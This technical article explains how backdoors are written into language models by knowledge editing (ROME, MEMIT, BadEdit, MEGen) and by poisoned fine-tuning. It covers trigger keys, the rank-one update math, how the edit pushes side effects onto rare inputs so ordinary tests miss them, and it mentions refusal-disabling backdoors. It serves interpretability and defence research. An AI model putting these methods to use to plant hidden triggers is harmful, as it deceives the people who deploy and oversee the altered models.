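# Backdoors Written by Knowledge Editing and Backdoors Learned by Fine-Tuning

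## What a backdoor is and the two ways of installing one

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behavior that depends on a trigger in the input. The model acts normally until the trigger appears, and then it produces an output that an attacker chose beforehand. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style or a topic. Ordinary testing will rarely expose a backdoor because ordinary test inputs do not contain the trigger, so the many people who download pre-trained models from public repositories and adapt them may not notice one.

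Sentiment classification provides a small, harmless example. A user gives the model a sentence from a film review and asks whether its sentiment is positive or negative. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) altered GPT-2 XL, an openly available OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, so that it answers "Negative" whenever the review contains the rare string "tq", even if the review is positive. The string had no such effect on the original model, but the altered model answered "Negative" for every test review containing it. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the original model labeled 86.12% of ordinary reviews correctly and the altered model 86.08%.

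The two standard measures of a backdoor are attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the hidden behavior, and clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model still handles correctly. ASR alone means little, because a model that answered "Negative" to everything would score 100% if "Negative" were the attacker's target. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) therefore counts only triggered inputs whose correct label differs from the target, and also reports how often the model gives the target label to untriggered inputs that should have a different one. Open-ended behaviors also need a judge. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate safety classifier to decide whether some outputs are harmful. ASRs from different studies therefore don't measure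 quite the same thing.

### The parts of the model that matter

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the state of token $i$ after layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

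where $a$ is what the layer's attention adds and $m$ is what its MLP, or feed-forward part, adds. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for each possible next token.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head adds a weighted mix of information from the tokens so far to the current token's vector. In the sentiment example, "tq" may sit in the middle of the review while the answer comes out at the end, so at least one head has to carry the trigger's influence forward. Consistent with this, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention in backdoored models concentrates on trigger tokens, most visibly in a small set of heads and only when the trigger is present, while clean models show no such preference. A high attention weight does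 not prove that the head causes the behavior, so the interventions described below test whether it does.

The MLP works on one token at a time and has two matrices. The input matrix $W_{fc}$, followed by a nonlinearity, turns the token's vector into a key $k$. The output matrix $W_{proj}$ turns the key into a value, $v = W_{proj}\,k$, which joins the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat the output matrix as a memory in which each key retrieves a value. (Li and colleagues adopt the same picture but swap the names of the two matrices, which can trip up anyone who reads the papers side by side. The "keys" and "values" inside attention heads are a different thing again.)

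In this picture, a small change to one matrix could act as a backdoor. A rank-one update adds the outer product of two vectors to the matrix, $W' = W + u\,w^{\top}$. For a key $k$, the output then changes by $u\,(w^{\top}k)$, which is $u$ scaled by how well $k$ matches $w$. If $w$ matches the keys that the trigger "tq" produces and hardly any others, the update adds $u$ to the residual stream almost only when the trigger is present.

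Fine-tuning changes weights differently. It continues the model's training on new examples, and gradient descent adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which lowers the error a little. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and trains only two thin matrices beside it. In the notation of Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, the result is

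$$W_{tuned} = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 16$, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers in place of about 16.8 million. At $r = 1$ a LoRA update has the same algebraic form as a rank-one edit, so the form of a weight change does not reveal how someone arrived at it.

### Tools for tracing a behavior

Ablation tests whether the behavior depends on a component by replacing that component's output with zero or an average. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses a milder variant that forces one attention head at a time to spread its attention evenly. In the layers that mattered most, this lowered ASR by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger.

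Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Copying an activation from an untriggered run into a triggered one tests whether the component is necessary for the behavior, and copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient. If two components are each sufficient, replacing either one's activation in a triggered run changes little, so a researcher who tests only for necessity will miss both.

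A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that splits an activation into a few active directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is an SAE feature, and many, though not all, can be described in words. Steering adds a direction to the residual stream or subtracts one from it, $h' = h + \alpha d$, to strengthen or suppress a behavior. Mahmoud and colleagues subtract a feature on triggered prompts to see whether the backdoor fails, and add it on clean prompts to see whether the hidden behavior appears without the trigger.

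### Calculating a backdoor and training one

An edited backdoor comes from a knowledge-editing method, which changes what a model has stored, usually a single fact. Meng and colleagues, for example, make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. To install a backdoor this way, the attacker takes the key that the trigger produces in a middle layer, finds a value that would lead the model to the wanted answer, and solves for the weight change that maps the key to the value. The search for the value uses an optimizer but leaves the weights fixed. Li and colleagues needed 15 examples and about two minutes to backdoor GPT-2 XL.

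To install a backdoor by fine-tuning, an attacker trains the model on a mixture of ordinary examples and poisoned examples, which pair a triggered input with the output the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't select a layer or a key, and gradient descent determines the weights that implement the backdoor. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with the same "tq" trigger. The ASR was 73.65% with 15 examples and 99.37% with the full dataset of 67,349. They wanted to show the advantages of editing, so they compared the two methods on efficiency, success and side effects, but not on what happened inside the models.

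Labels in the literature do not always follow this division. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) groups BadEdit under weight manipulation with LWP, which Li and colleagues describe as tuning particular layers on poisoned data. Li and colleagues use "weight poisoning" for fine-tuning on a poisoned dataset. It is more useful to separate methods that compute a weight change from methods that learn one.

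### What "the same mechanism" can mean

Suppose one attacker uses knowledge editing to install a backdoor in a classifier with the trigger "tq", another installs one with the same trigger by fine-tuning, and both reach a 100% attack success rate (ASR). Whether the two backdoors share a mechanism depends on what we compare.

Two backdoors may share a behavior, meaning that the same inputs lead to the same outputs. They may share an internal path, meaning that the trigger's influence travels through the same positions, layers, heads and MLPs. Or they may share a weight change, meaning that the same matrices moved in the same directions. Identical weight changes to identical models give identical paths and behavior, but the reverse doesn't always hold, because many weight changes can produce the same path and many paths can lead to the same answer.

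Wang and colleagues installed the same backdoor by poisoned fine-tuning and by a direct edit, which produced similar behavior but very different changes to the weights. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to sort news articles into four categories. The backdoor makes the model answer "Sports" when the word "flag" follows the article. Both methods reached 100% ASR, with clean accuracy of 94.02% for poisoned fine-tuning and 94.50% for the edit. Poisoned fine-tuning changed 99.84% of the model's weights, while the edit changed 0.02%.

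That contrast is real but easy to overinterpret. The earlier clean fine-tuning installed no backdoor but also changed more than 99.99% of the weights, so the count mostly reflects that training changes nearly every weight and doesn't indicate how many changes the backdoor needs. The edit was also unusual, because GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote it after inspecting the weights, without using a knowledge-editing method. The two backdoors behaved alike in the researchers' test, which always put the trigger at the end of the article, but they might behave differently if it came in the middle. Wang and colleagues caution that weight differences do not establish a mechanism.

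Shuttleworth and colleagues found a similar split within fine-tuning, in models without backdoors. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached matching accuracy on the same tasks, but LoRA added strong new directions to the weight matrices that were unlike any of the original ones, whereas full fine-tuning almost never did. The term "fine-tuned backdoor" therefore covers more than one kind of weight change.

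There is less evidence on the internal path. In an unusual comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues installed one sentiment backdoor by LoRA and another by BadEdit, then tested the same SAE features on both. Their results suggest only partial overlap between the two.

### Construction and reuse

The change that installs a backdoor may create a connection or computation that the original model lacked (construction), or route a new input into a computation the model already had (reuse).

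In the sentiment classifier example, GPT-2 XL could already answer "Negative" to a harsh review. A backdoor that reuses this ability would make the state at "tq" resemble the state produced by a phrase like "a complete waste of time", and the model's usual processing would then produce the answer "Negative". A backdoor that builds its own route would instead link "tq" to the word "Negative" along a direction that no ordinary review activates.

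Every backdoor involves some construction, because the original model did not respond to the trigger. Backdoors differ in how far the new part of the path extends before it joins mechanisms the model already had. The labels therefore fit the stages of the path (detecting the trigger, carrying the signal, producing the output) better than they fit whole backdoors.

Good evidence for reuse requires the original model as a control. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, provide such evidence for an ordinary skill, keeping track of which object is in which box. They found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that together reproduce its full accuracy on the task, then switched off all other heads in three fine-tuned descendants. With only these 72 heads active, the descendants recovered between 88% and 97% of their accuracy, while random sets of the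 same size recovered almost none. In the two descendants with arithmetic training, the complete circuit had grown to 175 heads and roughly contained the old one. Copying activations from a fine-tuned model into the original also improved the original's performance. The same test would work for a backdoor. If the original model answers "Negative" when it receives the backdoored model's activation at "tq", then everything downstream of that point existed before the attack.

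Evidence for construction would be a component or connection that the triggered behavior needs and that has no comparable function in the original model. New components alone are not enough, because they may copy existing mechanisms. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that this happened when a model was fine-tuned on a language task. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that new circuits emerged in mathematical tasks, mainly through changed connections between components. It argues that studies find fine-tuning only strengthens existing mechanisms when they use tasks the model could already do. A backdoor resembles both cases, since the original model does not respond to the trigger but can often already produce the output.

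The evidence is mixed on whether language-switching backdoors reuse a model's ordinary language circuits. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models in which a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French or German. They compared the ten heads that matter most for the trigger with the ten that matter most for ordinary language choice. The overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 on the Jaccard index (shared items divided by all distinct items), or three to six shared heads, against almost none expected by chance. They interpreted this as reuse, but ablating the shared heads had no significant effect for French in the 8-billion-parameter model, so the overlap is weaker evidence in that case. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, examined the same 8-billion-parameter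 model and found that a classifier trained to recognize French in its activations did not detect the trigger's signal in most of the middle and later layers. The signal became French output chiefly in the last layer's MLP, which also handles ordinary French. The trigger therefore seems to use a partly separate pathway that joins the ordinary one near the output.

Interventions can also mislead about reuse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which patching changed the model's answer through a route that is inactive in normal operation. Steering a clean model until it answers "Negative" shows that the model contains some route to that answer, but not that "tq" uses it.

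Most studies examine only one way of installing a backdoor, so the comparison between edited and fine-tuned backdoors is largely indirect. Studies of the two methods tend to use different models, triggers and target behaviors, and any of these may explain a difference in findings as easily as the installation method does. The two language-switching studies concern triggers that entered during pre-training, before any editing or fine-tuning.

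## How an edit writes a trigger into MLP weights

The editing methods that install backdoors are based on Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues built to test a theory about where GPT models store facts. ROME finds the key, the value and the weight change for one MLP layer and one token position. For a backdoor, the trigger replaces the subject ("tq" instead of "Space Needle"), and the attacker's output replaces the new fact.

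### Where ROME edits

Meng and colleagues chose the layer and token for their edit with an experiment they call causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements and added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one clean internal state at a time. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only an MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only attention's contribution there recovered 1.6.

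"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. In tests at many combinations of layer and token, the edit worked best at the subject's last token, and its success on reworded prompts peaked at layer 18.

### Finding the key and the value

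The key at the subject's last token depends on the words before it, because attention has already mixed them in. Meng and colleagues therefore sample 50 short random passages from the model, each 2 to 10 tokens long, and put the subject $s$ after each passage $x_j$. They record the key at the last token every time and take the average:

$$k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s).$$

The value comes from a small optimization. Meng and colleagues replace the MLP's output at that token with a free vector $z$, and gradient descent adjusts $z$ to minimize

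$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \; + \; D_{KL}\left(P_z[x \mid p'] \,\|\, P[x \mid p']\right).$$

Here $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place, $o^*$ is the new answer ("Paris"), $p$ is the factual prompt, and $p'$ is a neutral prompt such as "Space Needle is a". The first term falls as $z$ makes "Paris" more likely. The second term, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, grows if $z$ changes what the model predicts about the subject in general. This term should keep the model treating the Space Needle as a tower while the edit changes its location to Paris. The best $z$ becomes the value $v$.

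The weights stay frozen during this search, so $v$ can work only through computations that the later layers can already carry out. ROME then changes one matrix in one layer to link the key to the value, and the model's original weights handle the signal from there. Those weights may not be working in an ordinary way, however, because the search can return any vector that produces the answer, including one that drives the later layers in a way that no ordinary sentence does.

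### Solving for the weight change

Meng and colleagues treat the output matrix $W$ as the best linear fit to the pairs it already holds, with the ordinary keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$. The new pair must hold exactly, and the fit to the old pairs should suffer as little as possible:

$$\text{minimize } \|W'K - V\| \quad \text{such that} \quad W'k = v.$$

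The solution is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}.$$

The matrix $C$ is the second-moment matrix of the ordinary keys. It measures how often and how strongly the keys from ordinary inputs point in each direction of key space. Nobody can recover the keys that the model computed in pre-training, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

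The formula is easier to read as a rank-one update $u\,w^{\top}$ with

$$u = v - Wk, \qquad w = \frac{C^{-1}k}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

The vector $u$ is the gap between the value that the layer returns now and the value it should return. The vector $w$ determines how much of this correction a key $x$ receives, through the match $w^{\top}x$. The requirement $W'k = v$ means only that $w^{\top}k = 1$, and many vectors satisfy it. What distinguishes them is the harm they do to ordinary keys $k_i$, which adds up to

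$$\sum_i \|u\,(w^{\top}k_i)\|^2 = \|u\|^2\, w^{\top}C\,w.$$

ROME's $w$ makes this sum smallest among all vectors with $w^{\top}k = 1$. Multiplying $k$ by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the components that ordinary inputs use heavily, relative to those they rarely use. The edit therefore responds mainly to what is unusual about the subject's key.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the layer has two-dimensional keys and values and returns each key unchanged, so $W$ is the identity matrix. Let $C = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, as if ordinary text had produced the key $(1,0)$ four times and $(0,1)$ once. The trigger's key is $k = (1,1)$, and the attacker wants the value $v = (0,2)$.

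The layer currently returns $(1,1)$ for the trigger, so the gap is $u = (0,2) - (1,1) = (-1,1)$. Next, $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$ and $k^{\top}C^{-1}k = 1.25$, which gives $w = (0.2, 0.8)$. The weight change is

$$u\,w^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & -0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Key | Match $w^{\top}x$ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger $(1,1)$ | 1 | $(-1, 1)$ |
| Common key $(1,0)$ | 0.2 | $(-0.2, 0.2)$ |
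| Rare key $(0,1)$ | 0.8 | $(-0.8, 0.8)$ |

The trigger's output changes exactly as the attacker asked. The common and rare keys overlap equally with the trigger's key, but the common key's output moves only a quarter as far as the rare key's. If the attacker ignored $C$ and used the plain direction of $k$, $w$ would be $(0.5, 0.5)$, the outputs for both keys would move by $(-0.5, 0.5)$, and the total disturbance $w^{\top}Cw$ would be 1.25 instead of 0.8.

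So $C^{-1}$ shifts most of the side effect onto inputs that seldom occur, where a test on ordinary text is least likely to find it. The same arithmetic may explain why a rare trigger suits this kind of edit. A trigger with the key $(0,1)$ would give $w = (0,1)$ and leave the output for the common key unchanged, whereas a trigger with the key $(1,0)$ could not be separated from the common key. In a real model, a rare word is less certain to have a rare key, because the key also reflects the words around it.

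The match is a dot product with no threshold. A key of $(2,2)$ would get twice the correction, and a key of $(4,-1)$ would get none because the two terms of its dot product cancel. An edited backdoor still appears to be either on or off, since the model gives one answer or another, and that sharpness has to come from the later layers and the final choice of a token.

ROME edits facts precisely. Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one in 100% of cases on the original prompt and 96.4% on reworded prompts. On related subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was still more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer matched ROME on the original prompt but scored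 only 40.4% on related subjects. For a backdoor, a low score on related subjects corresponds to the hidden behavior leaking onto inputs that merely resemble the trigger.

ROME has drawbacks that these scores don't measure. Fifteen volunteers compared its text with the output of a fine-tuning method that limits the size of the weight change, and they rated ROME's text as more fluent less often. The stored associations run in only one direction, so storing that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark does not store that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle. ROME also edits only one fact at a time.

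### Many edits at once: MEMIT

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, removed that last limit with a method called MEMIT. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) locates the main difference from ROME in one condition. ROME insists that the new pair hold exactly, while MEMIT includes new pairs in the same least-squares problem as the old ones and accepts a small error on each. That change allows a single formula for a whole batch. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and the gaps between wanted and current values as the columns of $R$, the weight change is

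$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}.$$

$C_0$ serves as $C$. Meng and colleagues compute it as $\lambda$ times the average of $kk^{\top}$ over sampled inputs. The factor $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets the weight of old associations relative to new ones.

For the toy case, with its single key and $C_0 = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, the formula gives $w = (1/9, 4/9)$, which is ROME's vector scaled down to five ninths of its length. The trigger's output moves by about $(-0.56, 0.56)$ instead of $(-1,1)$, and the common key's output by about $(-0.11, 0.11)$ instead of $(-0.2, 0.2)$. A larger $\lambda$ would shrink both shifts.

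MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. Causal tracing on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, pointed to the MLPs of layers 3 to 8. For each new fact, Meng and colleagues first optimize a change to the residual stream at layer 8 that would fully convey the fact. They then edit the layers in ascending order, recomputing the keys after each step because each edit alters the inputs of the layers above it. Layer 3 supplies one sixth of the change, layer 4 one fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

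After 10,000 edits with real-world facts, GPT-J gave the intended answer in 96.7% of cases and on 89.7% of paraphrased questions. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. Running ROME 10,000 times in a row gave 21.0% accuracy on the edited facts and 0.9% on unrelated facts.

MEMIT also degrades when edits are made one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time, using 2,000 CounterFact examples, and found that performance on neighboring facts declined continuously. MEMIT lost just over a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did. A backdoor needs far fewer edits, only a handful, but each later edit to a layer can still disturb what an earlier one wrote there.

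### From a fact to a trigger: BadEdit

A trigger is harder to write than a fact because, as Li and colleagues point out, a backdoor must fire on any input that contains the trigger, and the trigger's representation varies greatly with its context. By a middle layer, the key at "tq" after an angry opening differs from the key at "tq" after an admiring one, and ROME's single averaged key may lie far from both. Li and colleagues therefore use many key-value pairs for one backdoor.

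BadEdit starts from 15 ordinary examples of the target task. It makes a poisoned copy of each example by inserting the trigger at a random position, then computes one key-value pair from each copy. The key is the vector at the trigger's position in the chosen layer, averaged over several versions of the input with extra text added. The value is the vector that makes the attacker's label most likely for that example when placed at that position.

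In the toy layer, using more trigger keys in the edit strengthens the correction in triggered contexts. Suppose "tq" produces the key $(1,1)$ in one context and $(1, 0.5)$ in another, and both should receive the same correction $u$. If MEMIT's formula uses only the first key, the two contexts receive 56% and 33% of the correction. If it uses both keys, they receive 73% and 47%, but the unwanted share that the common key receives rises from 11% to 20%. A real layer has thousands of key dimensions, which leaves much more room to separate triggered keys from ordinary ones, but the same kind of trade-off remains.

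BadEdit's second addition addresses the damage to the task itself. Changing the model with poisoned examples can harm its handling of the same examples without the trigger. Li and colleagues therefore derive key-value pairs from the 15 clean originals too, with the correct label as the output, and add a second term to the update:

$$\Delta = R_b K_b^{\top}\left(C + K_bK_b^{\top}\right)^{-1} + R_c K_c^{\top}\left(C + K_cK_c^{\top}\right)^{-1}.$$

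The subscripts $b$ and $c$ mark the backdoor and clean pairs. As in MEMIT, each $R$ holds the differences between the target and current values, divided so that several layers share the correction.

Adding two separate solutions simplifies the original problem. As a result, the backdoor term protects ordinary inputs in general, through $C$, but doesn't specifically protect the clean examples, and the clean term doesn't account for how far the backdoor term will move those examples. Putting all the keys into one MEMIT solve would balance the two sets against each other. The clean term also reinforces correct answers to the task, so anyone who inspects a BadEdit model's weights sees the sum of this change and the backdoor.

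Guided by causal tracing, Li and colleagues edit layers 15 to 17 of GPT-2 XL and layers 5 to 7 of GPT-J, although their tests show that many other middle layers of GPT-2 XL also work. They split the poisoned examples into batches and apply the edits in sequence. Using all the examples in one step gave a lower ASR. With one to three batches, the ASR varied widely between triggers and tasks, and with five it came close to 100%. They attribute the difference to conflicting information from the poisoned examples, which gradual edits handle better.

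The formula suggests another reason batching could help. A least-squares edit falls short of its target, but a later batch starts from weights that already contain part of the backdoor. In the toy case with one key, a first pass delivers 56% of the correction, and a second pass with the same key raises the total to 80%. BadEdit's batches contain different examples but share a trigger, so later batches could close some of the remaining gap. The batch experiment does not separate this effect from the one Li and colleagues propose.

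With BadEdit, ten examples were enough for the sentiment backdoor, but a backdoor on factual statements needed about five more to be similarly effective.

### The rank of an edited backdoor

A single ROME edit makes a rank-one change to a weight matrix, but a BadEdit update can have a higher rank. In each term of BadEdit's formula, the matrix $K^{\top}$ has one row per key, and a product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, so each term's rank is at most its number of keys. If 15 examples supply 15 triggered keys and 15 clean ones, the total change to a layer can have a rank of up to 30. Dividing the examples into batches doesn't raise this limit, since the batches together still contain 30 keys.

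The edit is tightly constrained, even though it may alter nearly all the weights in a matrix. The output matrix of an MLP in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or about 10 million weights. The three edited matrices together hold about 31 million weights, or 2% of the model. But a rank-30 change to one matrix is fully described by 30 pairs of vectors, which contain 240,000 numbers in total.

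The actual rank can be much lower than the limit if the corrections point in the same direction. In the toy case with two trigger contexts, both keys had the same correction $u$, so the change was $u$ times a single vector and had rank one. BadEdit optimizes a separate value for each example, so the corrections will rarely be identical, but they may be very similar because the triggered examples all have the same target label. In that case, one direction would dominate the backdoor term even though its formal rank was 15. The clean term would add other directions because its examples have different labels.

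### Concepts as triggers

The trigger "tq" is a fixed string, but ROME's formula doesn't require the key to come from a particular word. *Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2025) uses a key that represents a concept, such as computer science. It takes the direction for that concept in the layer's activations, scales it to a suitable length, and uses the result as $k$. In a harmless version of the test, the edited model is meant to answer "No." to questions about the chosen concept and answer all others normally.

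The length of $k$ matters because the match equals 1 at $k$. Doubling the length of $k$ without changing its direction would halve $w$, so every prompt would match half as strongly. The length of $k$ therefore determines how much of the concept a prompt must contain to receive most of the correction.

Success then depends on how well the concept direction separates prompts. For some concepts in *Concept-ROT*, prompts about the concept overlap in score with other prompts, and for some, unrelated prompts even score higher. The backdoor fails for these concepts because an edit with a single key can rank inputs only by their position along one direction. Where the two groups overlap on that direction, a key of any length will misfire on unrelated prompts or miss relevant ones. An exact string avoids much of this difficulty because it always gives the model a distinctive token. A topic has no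 such token, and a question about the grammar of programming languages may have a representation close to that of a question about Latin grammar.

### Generated text as output

*MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) changes the output side of the edit by targeting a phrase that opens a passage, whereas BadEdit's sentiment backdoor targets a single label. If that phrase were "Let's talk about sailing", a triggered model could finish classifying a review and then write about boats. MEGen computes the value with MEMIT's procedure, optimizing a change to the residual stream that makes the phrase likely and then spreading this change over several layers.

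MEGen's edit optimizes only the phrase, but the edited models' outputs varied. Qiu and colleagues report that some reproduced the phrase and continued from it, some kept only part of its sentence structure, and others were free text on the subject without the phrase. A stored fixed string could account for the phrase but not for the varied continuations, which probably come from the model's ordinary ability to generate text. This makes MEGen a fairly clear case of an edit that adds a short new link to abilities the model already had, although this is an inference from the outputs because Qiu and colleagues did not trace the activations.

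MEGen's key also differs from BadEdit's. MEGen treats the trigger and the word or words just before it as one unit and takes the key at the unit's last token, where attention in the lower layers has already mixed the earlier words into the trigger's state. Qiu and colleagues intend the combination to activate the backdoor, so that the trigger word alone has less effect.

Every example in a MEGen batch has the same unit and the same target phrase, and only the task text after the unit differs. In a GPT-style model, later tokens cannot affect the state at an earlier one, so the task text does not change the key. The published formula averages the key over random passages placed before the unit, and the result should be nearly identical for all the examples in a batch. A batch of 30 would then make a nearly rank-one change to each layer. BadEdit inserts its trigger at random positions in different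 sentences, so its keys vary across examples.

A linear layer can return only one value for one key, so when examples in a batch have identical keys but different target values, the edit can at best store their average. Each MEGen example has its own optimized value because the task text after the trigger differs. The average of these values works well for all the examples if the values are similar, but it may work for none of them otherwise.

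On Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, MEGen's ASR for sentiment classification was at least 99.88% with every batch size from 5 to 30 examples. Qiu and colleagues counted a success if the output contained the target's keywords or if GPT-4 or a human reviewer recognized the intended content, which is a looser standard than matching a label. Untriggered inputs produced that content in at most 1.4% of cases on any task. The method also worked with 100 rewordings of the task instruction, with an average ASR of 99.23% for sentiment and 94.52% for sorting news articles by topic. However, each rewording had its own trigger and its own edit, so these results show that MEGen can be applied again to a new instruction, but not that one edit still works when the instruction is reworded.

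Results were weak on two tasks. On CounterFact, the ASR stayed near 94% with 5 to 20 examples and dropped to 62.76% with 30. Conflicting values under a shared key could cause this drop, though Qiu and colleagues do not test this explanation. On the news task, the edited models reached an ASR of at least 99.8% when the prompt contained only the instruction and the article. When the prompt included a few solved examples, the ASR ranged from 98.6% with a batch of 5 to 66.7% with a batch of 15, and it recovered only to 87.9% with a batch of 30.

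Qiu and colleagues suggest that solved examples make the context more complex and weaken the trigger. Li and colleagues saw a similar but much smaller tendency in some of their tests and proposed that the examples push the model toward correct answers. If the first explanation is right, the extra text may change the key at the trigger, so that the edited layer adds less of the correction. If the second is right, the layer may add the full correction, but the solved examples may outweigh it later. Measuring the match $w^{\top}x$ at the trigger, with and without the solved examples, would distinguish the two.

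## How fine-tuning on poisoned examples installs a backdoor

An attacker who fine-tunes a model supplies a dataset and a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The examples in the dataset must specify what triggers the backdoor, what it does and what should stay unchanged, which the key, the value and the matrix $C$ determine in an edit.

### The objective over clean and poisoned examples

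In *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) define the training objective as a weighted sum of two losses:

$$J(\theta) = L_{clean}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{poisoned}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the trainable weights, which training adjusts to minimize $J$. The two terms are the average losses on clean and on poisoned examples. Each loss grows as the model assigns less probability to the wanted answer, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the backdoor relative to ordinary behavior. Mahmoud and colleagues give the same objective for their fine-tuned backdoors. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, omit $\lambda$ and train on the union of the two sets, so the proportion of poisoned examples determines the backdoor's relative weight. They use 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones.

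The clean examples make the behavior depend on the trigger. Suppose a classifier's score for "Negative" is $b + t$ when "tq" is present and $b$ when it is absent, and a logistic function turns the score into a probability. Both $b$ and $t$ start at zero, so the probability of "Negative" starts at one half. With a step size of 1, a poisoned example raises $b$ and $t$ by 0.5 each. Training on poisoned examples alone would therefore push every review toward "Negative", because $b$ counts toward every score. A clean positive review lowers $b$ by 0.5 and doesn't change $t$. After one step on both examples together, $b$ is still zero and $t$ is 0.5, so the model leans toward "Negative" only when "tq" is present.

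The same cancellation happens in a full model to everything that triggered and clean inputs share, such as the prompt's wording. Li and colleagues set up their BadEdit baseline to exploit this by combining triggered copies of reviews with the originals, so that a pair can differ only in "tq" and the label. Training also needs clean negative reviews, because without them the model could satisfy the objective by answering "Positive" to every review that lacks the trigger.

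The model ties the backdoor to its trigger only as precisely as the training data contrasts triggered and untriggered examples. Iwahana and colleagues work with backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals even without a trigger. They therefore add untriggered requests of the same kind as the poisoned ones, paired with refusals, because 20,000 general-purpose examples don't teach the model to keep refusing such requests when the trigger is absent.

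*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang et al., 2025), another benchmark, measures how often a false trigger produces the target output. When the CBA attack was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a dataset of Twitter posts, the real trigger succeeded every time and clean accuracy was 92.5%, but false triggers also succeeded 99% of the time. With BadNets, the classic attack that inserts a fixed trigger into the training data, the real trigger succeeded 99% of the time and false triggers 10.5%. Clean accuracy hardly differed between the two attacks, so it did not reveal that false triggers also activated the CBA backdoor.

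In a post about their benchmark of backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe attaching 12,000 random vocabulary tokens and a list of likely triggers to test prompts. In most of the models the planted trigger worked well, but many other strings also produced the hidden behavior. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle of the list. The fine-tuning objective penalizes wrong answers only on examples in the dataset, so it doesn't constrain how the model responds to strings that never appear there.

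### One gradient step and one edit

The two-dimensional layer from the previous section, with trigger key $k = (1,1)$, wanted value $v = (0,2)$ and gap $u = (-1,1)$, allows an exact comparison. With the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\|v - Wk\|^2$ as the loss, one gradient step with step size $\eta$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,u\,k^{\top}.$$

The gradient descent update is rank-one, like ROME's, and writes the same direction $u$. It reads along $k$, while ROME's update reads along $C^{-1}k$.

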